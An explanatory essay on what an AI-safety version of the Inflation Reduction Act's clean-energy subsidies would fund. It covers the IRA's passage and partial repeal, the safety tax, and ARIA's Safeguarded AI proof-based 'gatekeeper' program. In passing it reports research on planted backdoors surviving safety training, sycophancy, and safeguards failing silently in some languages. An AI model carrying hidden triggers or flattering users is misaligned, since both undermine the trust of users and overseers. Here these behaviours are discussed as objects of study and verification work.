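# What an AI Version of Clean-Energy Industrial Policy Would Fund

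## How clean-energy subsidies work, and what an AI version would need

Industrial policy is government action meant to make particular industries or technologies grow. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) is a large recent American example. Passed in August 2022 and partly repealed by Congress in 2025, it subsidized clean energy, mostly through tax credits. The IRA worked mainly by making solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric cars cheaper to build and buy, and only to a small extent by making fossil fuels more expensive. Some researchers and advocates now want public money used in a similar way for AI safety.

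Writers have already compared AI policy with climate and energy policy. A 2023 blog essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, looked at how the climate movement won its victories, and a 2026 article in *Resources* magazine drew four lessons for AI from energy policy. Law professor Yonathan Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) uses tax breaks for efficient appliances as a model for rewarding safe AI.

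### Tax it, restrict it, or pay for something else

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't included in the price. A utility that buys coal power pays for the fuel, labor and plant, but not for the harm that the resulting warming does to other people. Coal therefore looks cheaper than it is, and utilities buy too much of it.

Governments can respond in three broad ways. They can tax the harm, for instance by charging for each ton of carbon dioxide, so that the price of coal power rises to reflect the harm. They can restrict it with emission limits, efficiency standards or a ban. Or they can pay for a clean substitute, a product that does the same job with less harm.

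A carbon tax has the better case on efficiency because it leaves every buyer free to find the cheapest way of cutting emissions, including using less energy. Its weakness is political. Reynolds (2024), in *U.S. Industrial Transformation and the "How" of 21st Century Industrial Strategy*, points out that a carbon tax visibly raises energy bills now, while the benefits go to other people later. Tax credits can lower energy prices, and their cost is added to the federal deficit, where few voters see it. Nordhaus and Trembath, early advocates of "make clean energy cheap", recall that putting public investment ahead of carbon pricing was a contrarian position twenty years ago. Most of the American center-left held that position by the time the IRA passed.

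Subsidies have problems of their own. Officials must name the favored product in advance, which critics call picking winners, and firms then lobby to have their products included. Some of the money also goes to projects that investors would have built anyway, a problem economists call a lack of additionality. A subsidy also leaves the harmful product on sale, so it reduces harm only if buyers switch.

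Actual laws mix the three. Ramseur (2023) explains in *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA)* that the IRA included both a charge on methane emissions from certain oil and gas facilities and $850 million in grants to help the same kinds of facilities emit less.

### What the IRA paid for

The law created or changed 21 energy tax provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Provisions* (2024). It also added grants and loans. The table gives one example of each main instrument, with the terms Congress first enacted.

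| Instrument | What earns the money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit per unit produced | Each kilowatt-hour sold, for ten years | 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour of wind or solar power (2023 rate), or five times that if the project meets wage and apprenticeship rules |
| Credit for investment | Money spent on building | 6% of the cost of a grid battery, or 30% under the same labor rules |
| Manufacturing credit | Making and selling a component in the United States | 10% of the sale price of a ship for installing offshore wind turbines |
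| Consumer credit | Buying the product | Up to $7,500 for a new electric car |
| Grants | Winning a competition that an agency runs | $7 billion to bring rooftop solar and other zero-emission technology to low-income communities |
| Loans | An agency's approval | Authority to guarantee up to $250 billion in loans for retooling energy infrastructure |

The developer of Tierra Bonita, a solar farm of roughly 400 megawatts in Texas, expected about $300 million in production credits over ten years, according to *Implementing Industrial Policy* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. A tax credit is normally worthless to a firm that owes no tax, so the IRA let developers sell most of these credits to companies that did. Tierra Bonita's developer sold its credits to an unnamed institution. Nonprofits and local governments could take cash instead. Any credit aimed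 at young companies without profits would need a similar arrangement.

Most of the credits were also "as of right," meaning that any company that met the published conditions could claim the money on its tax return, without an official choosing between applicants. This made them faster than grants. FAI contrasts them with the $52 billion in semiconductor grants that Congress passed the same summer, of which the government had formally awarded less than $1 billion almost two years later. The tradeoff was that the public could not see who received what, because tax returns are confidential, and that nearly all the credits had no ceiling. Congress's tax estimators expected the energy credits and deductions to cost $271 billion over ten years, but the actual cost depended on how much people built.

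A credit of this kind needs a condition simple enough to check on a tax return. Kilowatt-hours sold is such a condition.

### A worked example

Suppose coal power costs a utility $40 per megawatt-hour and solar power costs $50. (These numbers are invented.) The utility buys coal. If the government then offers a credit of $15 per megawatt-hour of solar, solar's price to the utility falls to $35 and the utility switches. Any credit above $10 would be enough. The IRA's base rate of $5.50 per megawatt-hour would be too small to change the utility's choice, and its full rate of $27.50 would be more than needed.

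A $15 tax on coal would also lead the utility to choose solar, since coal would then cost $55 and solar $50. The utility would pay $50 for power that used to cost it $40. Under the credit, it pays $35 and taxpayers cover the other $15. Solar costs $50 to produce in both cases, but the policies differ in who pays and in whether customers have a reason to use less electricity.

The credit would have to continue forever if solar's cost never fell. It can end because of the experience curve, the pattern by which a product's cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time total production doubles. If solar starts at $50 and its cost falls 20% per doubling, it costs 50 × 0.8ⁿ dollars after n doublings. One doubling brings it to $40, level with coal. A second brings it to $32, and the utility buys solar without the credit, provided coal still costs $40.

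This limits the total cost of the subsidy. If the world had made 100 million megawatt-hours of solar power when the program began, two doublings would mean making another 300 million. At $15 each, that would cost the government $4.5 billion, after which the cheaper technology would keep spreading without public money. Solar actually went through far more than two doublings. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* estimates that panels in 1975 cost about 400 times what they cost in 2023. If the price falls 20% with each doubling, a drop that large takes about 27 doublings.

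### Four tests

The example comes out well because of four facts about solar power. Each supplies a question to ask of any proposed subsidy for AI safety:

1. Does the subsidized thing displace the risky product?
2. Can it be counted?
3. Does it get cheaper with scale?
4. Does it create firms and workers who will defend the policy?

Displacement is nearly automatic in the clean-energy example because the utility needs a certain amount of power, so each megawatt-hour it buys from a solar farm is one it does not buy from a coal plant. In AI, the risky product is a very capable model made by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), and much safety work consists of improving that same model. Funding this work might make the model less dangerous, but it does not replace the model with something else. The 2023 essay expressed doubt that safe systems would ever beat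 unsafe ones on economic merit, as solar has beaten coal in many places, and suggested that controls on nuclear weapons might be a better comparison. The essay included no data to support this forecast.

A meter can measure solar power, but AI safety has no agreed unit. The obvious candidates are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general ability. A government that paid for higher scores could therefore end up paying for more powerful models.

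A subsidy can be temporary if costs fall, but otherwise it is a permanent expense. *building technology to drive ai governance*, an essay by a researcher at the AI-testing organization Transluce, compares cheap evaluation of AI systems to cheap solar power. But improvements in a technology support the case for a temporary subsidy only if the subsidized activity causes them.

The last question concerns policy feedback, the way a law creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. The IRA's terms gave many people a stake in it. Some credits were five times larger for projects that paid construction workers the prevailing wage, and projects in places that had depended on coal or oil earned a bonus. Reynolds counts over $500 billion in manufacturing investment that companies announced after 2021, about half of it in clean energy. Politicians can also stand in front of a wind farm, while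 success in AI safety may be harder to see because it may only mean that nothing terrible happened that year.

### The safety cost

In the example, solar starts out $10 more expensive than coal. The nearest thing in AI is the safety cost, which is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make an AI system safer. Researchers also call it the safety tax or the alignment tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) takes the idea from the researcher Paul Christiano, who meant the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that is not. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes.

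Solar's premium is a single dollar figure, but the usefulness a model loses to safety training depends on what one measures. *SAVeR²* (2026) takes a model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and subtracts its score afterward, counting the loss as zero if the score has not dropped. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measure usefulness more broadly. They compared four open models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful, and the loss was the share of comparisons that the altered copy won. It was generally higher in the five other languages they tested than in English. When the safety-trained model lost, it had often given a thinner answer rather than refused.

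They found that the model Qwen3 appeared to have a low safety cost in some languages, but only because its safeguards were failing to engage there. Without a separate check on safety, a subsidy for low safety cost would have rewarded that failure.

Does the cost fall as models grow? Some of the earlier work that Canale reviews suggests it can even turn negative: training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) somewhat worse at other tasks, and improved models of 13 and 52 billion. Canale's own approach is to treat each risk separately. The effort needed to hold a given risk to a fixed target is modeled as

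B = a × N^α

where N is the size or capability of the model and α says how fast the effort grows. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means safety takes a shrinking share of it, and an α above 1 means a growing share.

The first measurements differ by risk. For small text classifiers attacked with adversarial inputs, α was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive computing. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (−0.05), while the effort for risky stated dispositions grew slowly (0.48). The estimate for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89 but too uncertain to classify. A planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, was quick to remove when the trigger was known, but otherwise survived safety training at four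 of five model sizes.

These figures are encouraging for some risks, though Canale does not claim that they hold for frontier models. Canale's curve is plotted against model size, whereas solar's experience curve is plotted against cumulative production, which is the kind of scale a subsidy increases.

### Why the market undersupplies safety research

Subsidies can be needed even when safety costs little, because two externalities weaken developers' incentive to pay for it. Outsiders bear much of the harm from unsafe systems, and rivals share much of the benefit from research into safer ones.

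AI's harms resemble pollution, a comparison the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes directly. The 2026 edition gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which harm victims in ways the product's price does not reflect. More testing also takes time, and a developer that delays a release to do it may lose customers to one that does not.

A safety technique is mostly an idea, so competitors can copy it once it is public. Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. Suppose a technique costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $20 million to the industry, but no single company would pay to develop it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and concludes that the market probably supplies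 too little of it. Such undersupply is the standard argument for public research grants in any field.

Nobody has established how large the shortfall is. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. That ratio alone does not show how much safety spending would be right, and according to the 2025 safety report, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

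Theory also suggests that the market will supply some safety work on its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The agencies suffer when their chatbots give bad legal advice, so they spend on safety, and competition generally pushes them to spend more than would maximize the industry's profit. The language model's provider may spend too little, because its negotiated fees capture only part of the value its safety work creates for others. The paper covers only everyday errors like these and excludes catastrophic risks. Many victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the provider or the agencies, so they could not pay for their own protection through fees.

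## The Inflation Reduction Act: how it passed and what survived

The IRA's supporters expected its subsidies to create companies and workers who would defend the law. But Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in November 2024, and by the following July, less than three years after the law passed, they had ended or cut back many of its tax credits.

### Passage on one party's votes

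Democrats passed the IRA through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most other bills need. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 on August 7, 2022, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House passed it 220 to 207 five days later, according to Surf Wiki's *Inflation Reduction Act*. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

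With the Senate evenly split, any one Democrat could block the bill. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, came closest to doing so. According to Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it*, the Biden administration treated the emphasis on subsidies more as a concession to Manchin than as a policy it believed in. Progressives wanted the White House to break off talks with Manchin and restrict fossil fuels by regulation instead.

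Subsidies also had a better chance of passing than the alternatives. A bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits had died in the Senate during Barack Obama's first term. *Same old story with a different ending*, which draws on 12 years of surveys and interviews with leading climate-policy figures, finds that the field was still polarized when the IRA passed. The paper describes the law as a compromise that largely spared fossil-fuel interests.

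### The green vortex

The journalist Robinson Meyer called the supporters' theory "the green vortex" in a 2021 article for *The Atlantic*. According to the theory, subsidies make clean technology cheaper, which lowers political resistance to taxing or restricting fossil fuels. In the coal and solar example above, a ban on coal would at first add $10 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, but it would add nothing once solar has fallen to $40. Political scientists call putting subsidies first and restrictions later "policy sequencing."

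The theory also depends on companies. Meyer borrowed it from the political scientist Nina Kelsey, who studied the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He retells her account in a 2026 Heatmap interview, *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*. The United States opposed international limits on ozone-destroying chemicals until American manufacturers realized they could sell the replacements. The manufacturers then lobbied for the treaty, and later for stricter versions of it.

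In a 2015 *Science* paper on climate policy around the world, Kelsey, the law professor Eric Biber and two co-authors found that "carrots buy sticks": subsidies and tax credits often laid the foundation for later regulation, because the industries that grew up on them became allies in passing it. On the day of the 2024 election, *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks*, a Legal Planet piece by a colleague of Biber's, argued that subsidies are also harder to repeal than regulations, and that repeal of the IRA was looking "increasingly unlikely." This claim was separate from the 2015 finding, which concerned the order in which governments adopt policies. The new evidence was mainly that eighteen House Republicans had asked their Speaker to spare the energy credits, and that he had promised to cut selectively.

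Some Democrats also expected voters to reward the party in places that gained factories. Most of the private money had gone to Republican areas. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) found that 78% of the $421 billion in clean-energy investment that companies had announced by September 2024 was in districts with Republican representatives. Brookings' *The Bidenomics investment boom in red America* found a similar pattern across a wider set of industries. Counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 produce about 37% of national output but had received over 73% of the announced investment.

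### What Congress ended and what it kept

Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax and spending cuts, on July 4, 2025. The table shows what it did to the main energy credits. The dollar figures are projections by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, taken from the two parts of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Most run through 2033 or 2034.

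| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and other renewable projects begun before 2025 | Kept | None |
| Newer zero-emission power plants and storage | Wind and solar lose the credits unless construction began before July 5, 2026 or the plant produces power before 2028. Nuclear, geothermal, batteries and others get full credit if construction begins before 2034 | Saves $152.2 billion |
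| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with new limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $10.9 billion |
| Making clean-energy components | Ended for wind parts after 2027 and phased out sooner for critical minerals; coal for steelmaking added | Saves $48.8 billion |
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended September 30, 2025 | Saves $189.7 billion |
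| Home solar and home efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 | Saves $98.6 billion |
| Vehicle chargers, efficient new homes and commercial buildings | Ended after June 2026 | Saves $7.5 billion |
| Clean hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $5.9 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended two years, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel | Costs $25.7 billion |

The savings total about $500 billion, or roughly $466 billion after subtracting the extra spending on carbon capture and fuels. Both totals are approximate because the periods differ slightly from credit to credit.

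Developers who had started building before 2025 were the largest group that Congress left alone. In 2023 the tax committee estimated that abolishing the IRA's additions to their two credits would save $106 billion from 2026 to 2033. The deadline for newer wind and solar projects to start construction has passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026) explains that projects that missed it must be producing power before January 1, 2028, to qualify for the credits.

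The share of the law that Congress repealed is hard to estimate. The 2025 changes to the electricity, carbon-capture and manufacturing credits save about $190 billion, roughly half of the $375 billion or so that full repeal would have saved under the 2023 estimates. But the committee changed its methods or assumptions between the two dates, and it projected a larger saving from restricting the newer investment credit ($136.7 billion) than it had earlier projected from abolishing that credit altogether ($90.5 billion).

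Households lost nearly all their clean-energy tax credits. In 2023, 487,990 people claimed the credit for new electric cars, for an average of $6,709 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress ended that credit less than three months after the 2025 budget reconciliation law took effect. An amendment to save the credit for home efficiency improvements failed in the Senate 49 to 51, according to the *Summary of Select Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill* from Senator Shaheen's office.

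Congress mostly spared subsidies for power sources that play a small role today. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the economist Noah Kaufman notes that subsidies for advanced nuclear and geothermal power are fairly cheap, and that people can support them as a boost to innovation whatever they think about climate change. Wind and solar, which supply most new generating capacity, lost their long-term credits. Under the green vortex theory, the opposite should have happened, because the industries that had grown largest should have been best able to defend themselves.

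A late draft of the bill included a new tax on future wind and solar facilities, but the Senate dropped it after several moderate members objected, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### The Republicans who might have resisted

In January 2025 Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might vote against a large-scale repeal. Fourteen of them had signed the letter to the Speaker and were still in the House. The other 18 scored well on a simple index that combined private clean-energy investment in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's record on environmental votes. Because the Republican majority was so small, the researchers thought the IRA would probably survive in an amended form, with the electric-car credits among the likely cuts.

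The House passed the final bill 218 to 214 on July 3, with every sitting member voting, according to the Clerk of the House. Only two Republicans opposed it, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, as Hutzler and Peller (2025) reported in *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy bill*. Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 on the list to vote no. The other 31 voted for the bill, including all 14 who had signed the letter. If two of those 31 had voted no, the vote would have tied, which defeats a bill in the House.

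Fitzpatrick does not fit the theory well. Mihan and Fankhauser recorded no clean-energy investment in his district and put him on their list because he had the strongest environmental voting record of any House Republican. Richard Hudson's North Carolina district had the most investment of any Republican seat, $12.8 billion, but Hudson, who held a safe seat, had not signed the letter and voted for the bill. Only two of the 25 Republicans with the most investment in their districts had signed the letter.

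This vote is a crude measure of support for the credits. The bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and most of the rest of his domestic program, and Mihan and Fankhauser had warned that party leaders might force even the letter's signers into line. Members could also bargain over the text before voting for the result. The vote does show that none of the 14 signers would defeat their party's main bill to save the credits.

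### Whether voters gave anyone credit

Voters can reward a law only if they notice its effects and know who was responsible. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley tested both conditions in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (2026). They surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and measured how far each person lived from the nearest new wind farm, solar farm or clean-energy factory. They then compared people within the same state, adjusting for differences such as income, party and the local workforce.

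Nationally, 27% of respondents said they had seen a new clean-energy project in their community during the past year. The fifth who lived closest to a project were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to say so than the fifth who lived farthest away. The surveys did not find that they were more likely to hold President Biden responsible, but could rule out only effects above about 6.7 points.

Nationally, 49% of respondents considered their governor very or extremely responsible for clean-energy investment in their state, compared with 41% for Biden. The researchers acknowledge that asking about "your state" may have favored governors. But governors had also worked harder for the credit. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that the share governors had commented on was 17 percentage points higher than the Biden administration's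 share. Companies thanked a wide range of people, most often governors and local officials. When Biden or his officials spoke about a project, they mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had voted for, more often than the IRA.

Gazmararian saw how this worked in Weirton, West Virginia, where a battery company had built a plant on the site of an old steel mill. He told Heatmap that he asked a local politician who was responsible for the plant. The politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the pet that Governor Jim Justice took to ribbon cuttings.

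Other researchers studied votes, most of them using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in voting between two elections in counties that received investment with the change in similar counties that did not. For example, if Democrats lost 2 points in counties with a new factory and 2.15 points in the others, the estimated effect of the factory would be 0.15 points in the Democrats' favor.

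*Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* found almost exactly that. It matched counties with announced low-carbon investments to counties that had been about equally likely to get them, and estimated a gain of 0.153 percentage points in the Democratic share of the 2024 presidential vote. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.100 points to a gain of 0.405. In a county with 100,000 votes for the two main parties, the central estimate is about 150 votes and the top of the range is about 400.

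Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026), in *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, extended the comparison to congressional and governors' races, weighting the counties without investment to resemble those with it. They found no consistent reward or punishment from voters in any of these elections. They note that the absence of punishment is itself a finding, because earlier studies had found that voters punished governments for major climate reforms.

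Three further estimates fall on either side of zero:

- The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, estimated that Kamala Harris gained about 0.11 points in the median county. Its count of projects includes those under the infrastructure and semiconductor laws as well as the IRA.
- *Unrequited Love* compared places just inside and just outside the boundary for the IRA's bonus for former fossil-fuel communities. The Democratic share was 0.39 points lower where projects could claim the bonus, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.02 points lower.
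- Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found no general effect but a shift of 2 to 3 points toward Democrats in counties under pressure from both import competition and the cost of cutting emissions.

Pike reports the only sizable gain. That result comes from a subset of counties in one election, although Pike found a similar difference in survey data on individual voters. In Michigan, the effect also faded with distance from the new plant.

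All of these designs compare places with and without projects, so they would miss any effect that the law had on voters everywhere. The consumer credits, which people could claim in any county, might have had such an effect.

### Why the law did not hold

The IRA was a political success in a limited sense. Democrats got it through a Senate where they had no votes to spare, and it caused little backlash. The Slow Boring essay contrasts it with Obama's health-care law, which set off a mass protest movement. Many companies built projects and will be paid for them, because Congress did not take back credits from wind and solar farms already under construction. But the law didn't win Democrats a measurable number of votes, and it persuaded at most one of the listed Republicans to oppose the repeal.

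It didn't lead to restrictions either. The 2025 law that cut the subsidies also ended the fines for carmakers that miss federal fuel-economy standards. The Biden administration had not really followed the sequence anyway. It tightened rules on appliances and raised fees for drilling on public land while the subsidies were still new, and the Slow Boring essay blames such restrictions for much of the backlash that Democrats did face.

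In *After the Green Vortex*, Nordhaus concludes that the strategy failed. He writes that early advocates of such subsidies wanted them to end once the technology could compete. He argues that after 2018 Democrats came to see the spending as the goal, and that the IRA tied the end of its main electricity credits to deep cuts in national emissions instead of to falling costs. He also thinks Democrats misjudged the priorities of Republicans in competitive districts, who put more weight on Medicaid and the federal deduction for state and local taxes in the 2025 negotiations.

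The Slow Boring essay replies that the law needed more time. If Harris had won in 2024, the subsidies would have had four more years to produce results and would have been harder to repeal. Gazmararian and colleagues also allow that some projects may affect opinion later. Factories take years to build, and many were still unfinished when people voted.

The political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd doubt that an earlier start would have helped. For the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, they interviewed people around two Ford battery plants, one in Michigan and one in Kentucky. Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the IRA, and both states had spent decades trying to attract a carmaker to the sites. Local leaders credited state money and expected the projects to continue whatever Washington did, but in December 2025 Ford announced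 large layoffs at the Kentucky plant. Most of the future factory workers did not live nearby yet, but the projects' opponents did. In 2024, challengers campaigning against the Michigan plant replaced three local officials in its township. More time might therefore have strengthened opponents as well as supporters, though two plants can't settle the question for the whole country.

A different explanation is that only bipartisan laws last. Nordhaus notes that the semiconductor and infrastructure laws, which had Republican votes, survived 2025 largely intact. Driessen (2026), in *Were Green Tax Credits Doomed From the Start?*, describes the repeal as one party reversing part of the other party's law. He considers it unusual because Congress more often extends temporary credits or lets them expire than cancels them early.

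This explanation doesn't fully account for which credits survived. Nuclear power, carbon capture and batteries kept theirs even though only Democrats had voted for the IRA. Bipartisan support for a technology seems to have mattered more than who voted for the original bill. Company lobbying may also have helped. Gazmararian told Heatmap that carmakers seemed to fight harder for the manufacturing credit, which partly survived, than for the consumer credit for electric cars, which did not survive.

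Obama's health-care law is the clearest counterexample. It passed on Democratic votes alone, and much of it survived Trump's attempt to repeal it in 2017. Gazmararian attributes its survival to benefits that people received directly and could trace to the federal government. Meyer singles out the rule that insurers cannot turn away people who are already ill. The electric-car credit was also a direct federal benefit, and hundreds of thousands of people had claimed it, but most of them had no continuing stake in it because they already had the car and the money. Someone with a chronic illness would still need the insurance rule the following year.

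## Funding AI systems designed to be safer

The closest AI equivalent of solar power would be a different kind of AI that does the same work as today's models with less danger. Several governments are paying researchers to look for one. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, runs a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a smaller program called CLARA. ARIA's program is the most instructive because ARIA set out to create a substitute for today's models, published its reasoning and then changed course.

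### ARIA's original design

Developers mostly check a model by testing it, either with a set of questions or by having skilled people try to provoke it into bad behavior. A test can reveal a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about how the model would respond to questions that nobody asked. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's founding document, proposed proving a limit on harm that would hold in every situation of a defined kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of this approach in general terms: a model of the world, a safety specification and a way of verifying that the AI meets that specification.

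For an AI that controls a power grid, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with AI help, write a mathematical model of the grid that covers how demand varies, how lines fail and what each command does. Human experts audit it.
2. They write a specification of what must not happen. It might require that the AI's commands have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of injuring someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
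3. Developers adapt a frontier model into a controller for this one job, in a form that is easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. It produces a "proof certificate," which a small and simple piece of software can check.
5. Once the controller is running, monitoring software looks for signs that the real grid differs from the model. A simpler backup controller takes over when verification fails.

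Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper." The AI that finds the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, since the checker will reject an invalid certificate whoever wrote it. What the certificate establishes has the form

P(harm by time t, starting from s) ≤ p, for every starting state s that the model allows

The words "for every" are the advantage over testing, and "that the model allows" is the main weakness.

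ARIA divided the work into three strands, each a response to an objection that Dalrymple expected.

| Strand | Objection it was meant to answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | ARIA canceled it in November 2025 |
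| Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | ARIA moved its main focus to cybersecurity |

The last two objections are about displacement, one of the four tests that a clean-energy subsidy passes easily. Dalrymple took them seriously, writing that a system's safety does not matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives."

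### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit for the machine-learning strand of *Safeguarded AI*, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to the programme's funding page. It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive "by default."

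The grant would therefore have funded work that would have happened without it. An agency that chooses which projects to fund can notice this and stop, as ARIA did. A tax credit open to any qualifying company would have kept paying until the legislature changed it.

In the applications strand, ARIA wanted to show that selling access to a verified system for a specific task would be far less risky than selling access to a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page says the plan rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. AI progress disproved this, so ARIA dropped its planned second funding call for uses such as energy grids and supply chains.

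The projects already under way could continue. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This groundwork was useful but did not show whether a customer would choose a verified system over a general-purpose one.

Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into tools and acknowledges that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The program, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on making society harder to damage.

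### What the cybersecurity money buys

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals that opened in May, offered £20 million for software whose key security properties come with machine-checked proofs. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" at about £2.5–3.5 million each and one "red team" at £2–3 million. It expected a typical blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. In each cycle, the blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

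ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting proposals.

In climate terms, most of this is adaptation. A verified firewall reduces the damage an AI-assisted attacker can do without replacing any AI model, much as a sea wall reduces the damage from warming without replacing any coal. That may be a good use of £22 million. It also avoids the displacement problem, because the firewall only has to compete with other firewalls.

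Results are also easier to measure here, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. This is about as close as AI safety gets to metering electricity. But a proof can pass even if the property it proves is trivial, so paying per proof would reward trivial work. To address this, ARIA has its staff approve each target. ARIA also limits the claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine. It estimates that these account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, with the rest involving methods such as phishing and compromised suppliers.

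### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few organizations could afford such proofs. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Georges Gonthier's team spent about six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a 1963 result about symmetry, and finished in 2012.

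AI has cut this labor sharply. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf models had to write software that provably met each of 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, but on only 27% in Lean, which many mathematicians use. By October 2026, the frontier developer Anthropic and the company Theorem had applied Anthropic's model Claude to software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A security property is usually narrower than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved, so the two efforts are not directly comparable.

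### From theorems to the open world

Gonthier's team knew exactly what it had to prove when it began work on the odd-order theorem. Mathematicians had settled the theorem's statement decades earlier, and no event outside mathematics could make it false. Specifying what to prove about software is harder but still manageable. "No input can make this library write outside its own memory" is a precise claim about code and a processor, both of which people designed. Even so, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete or may leave out a real line of attack. Manufacturers often describe a processor's behavior only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two versions of the chip behave differently.

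An AI agent that answers email and spends money deals with people, who respond to what it does. The rule "Do not deceive anyone" has no agreed formal definition. Even the injury rule in the power-grid example, which sounds precise, requires a definition of injury and a model of what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Someone must also decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. ARIA is funding social scientists to work on how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

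A proof cannot make up for a bad model. Suppose engineers prove that the risk of a serious accident is at most one in a million if their model is right, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. (These numbers are invented.) If anything could happen in that case, the most they can guarantee is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

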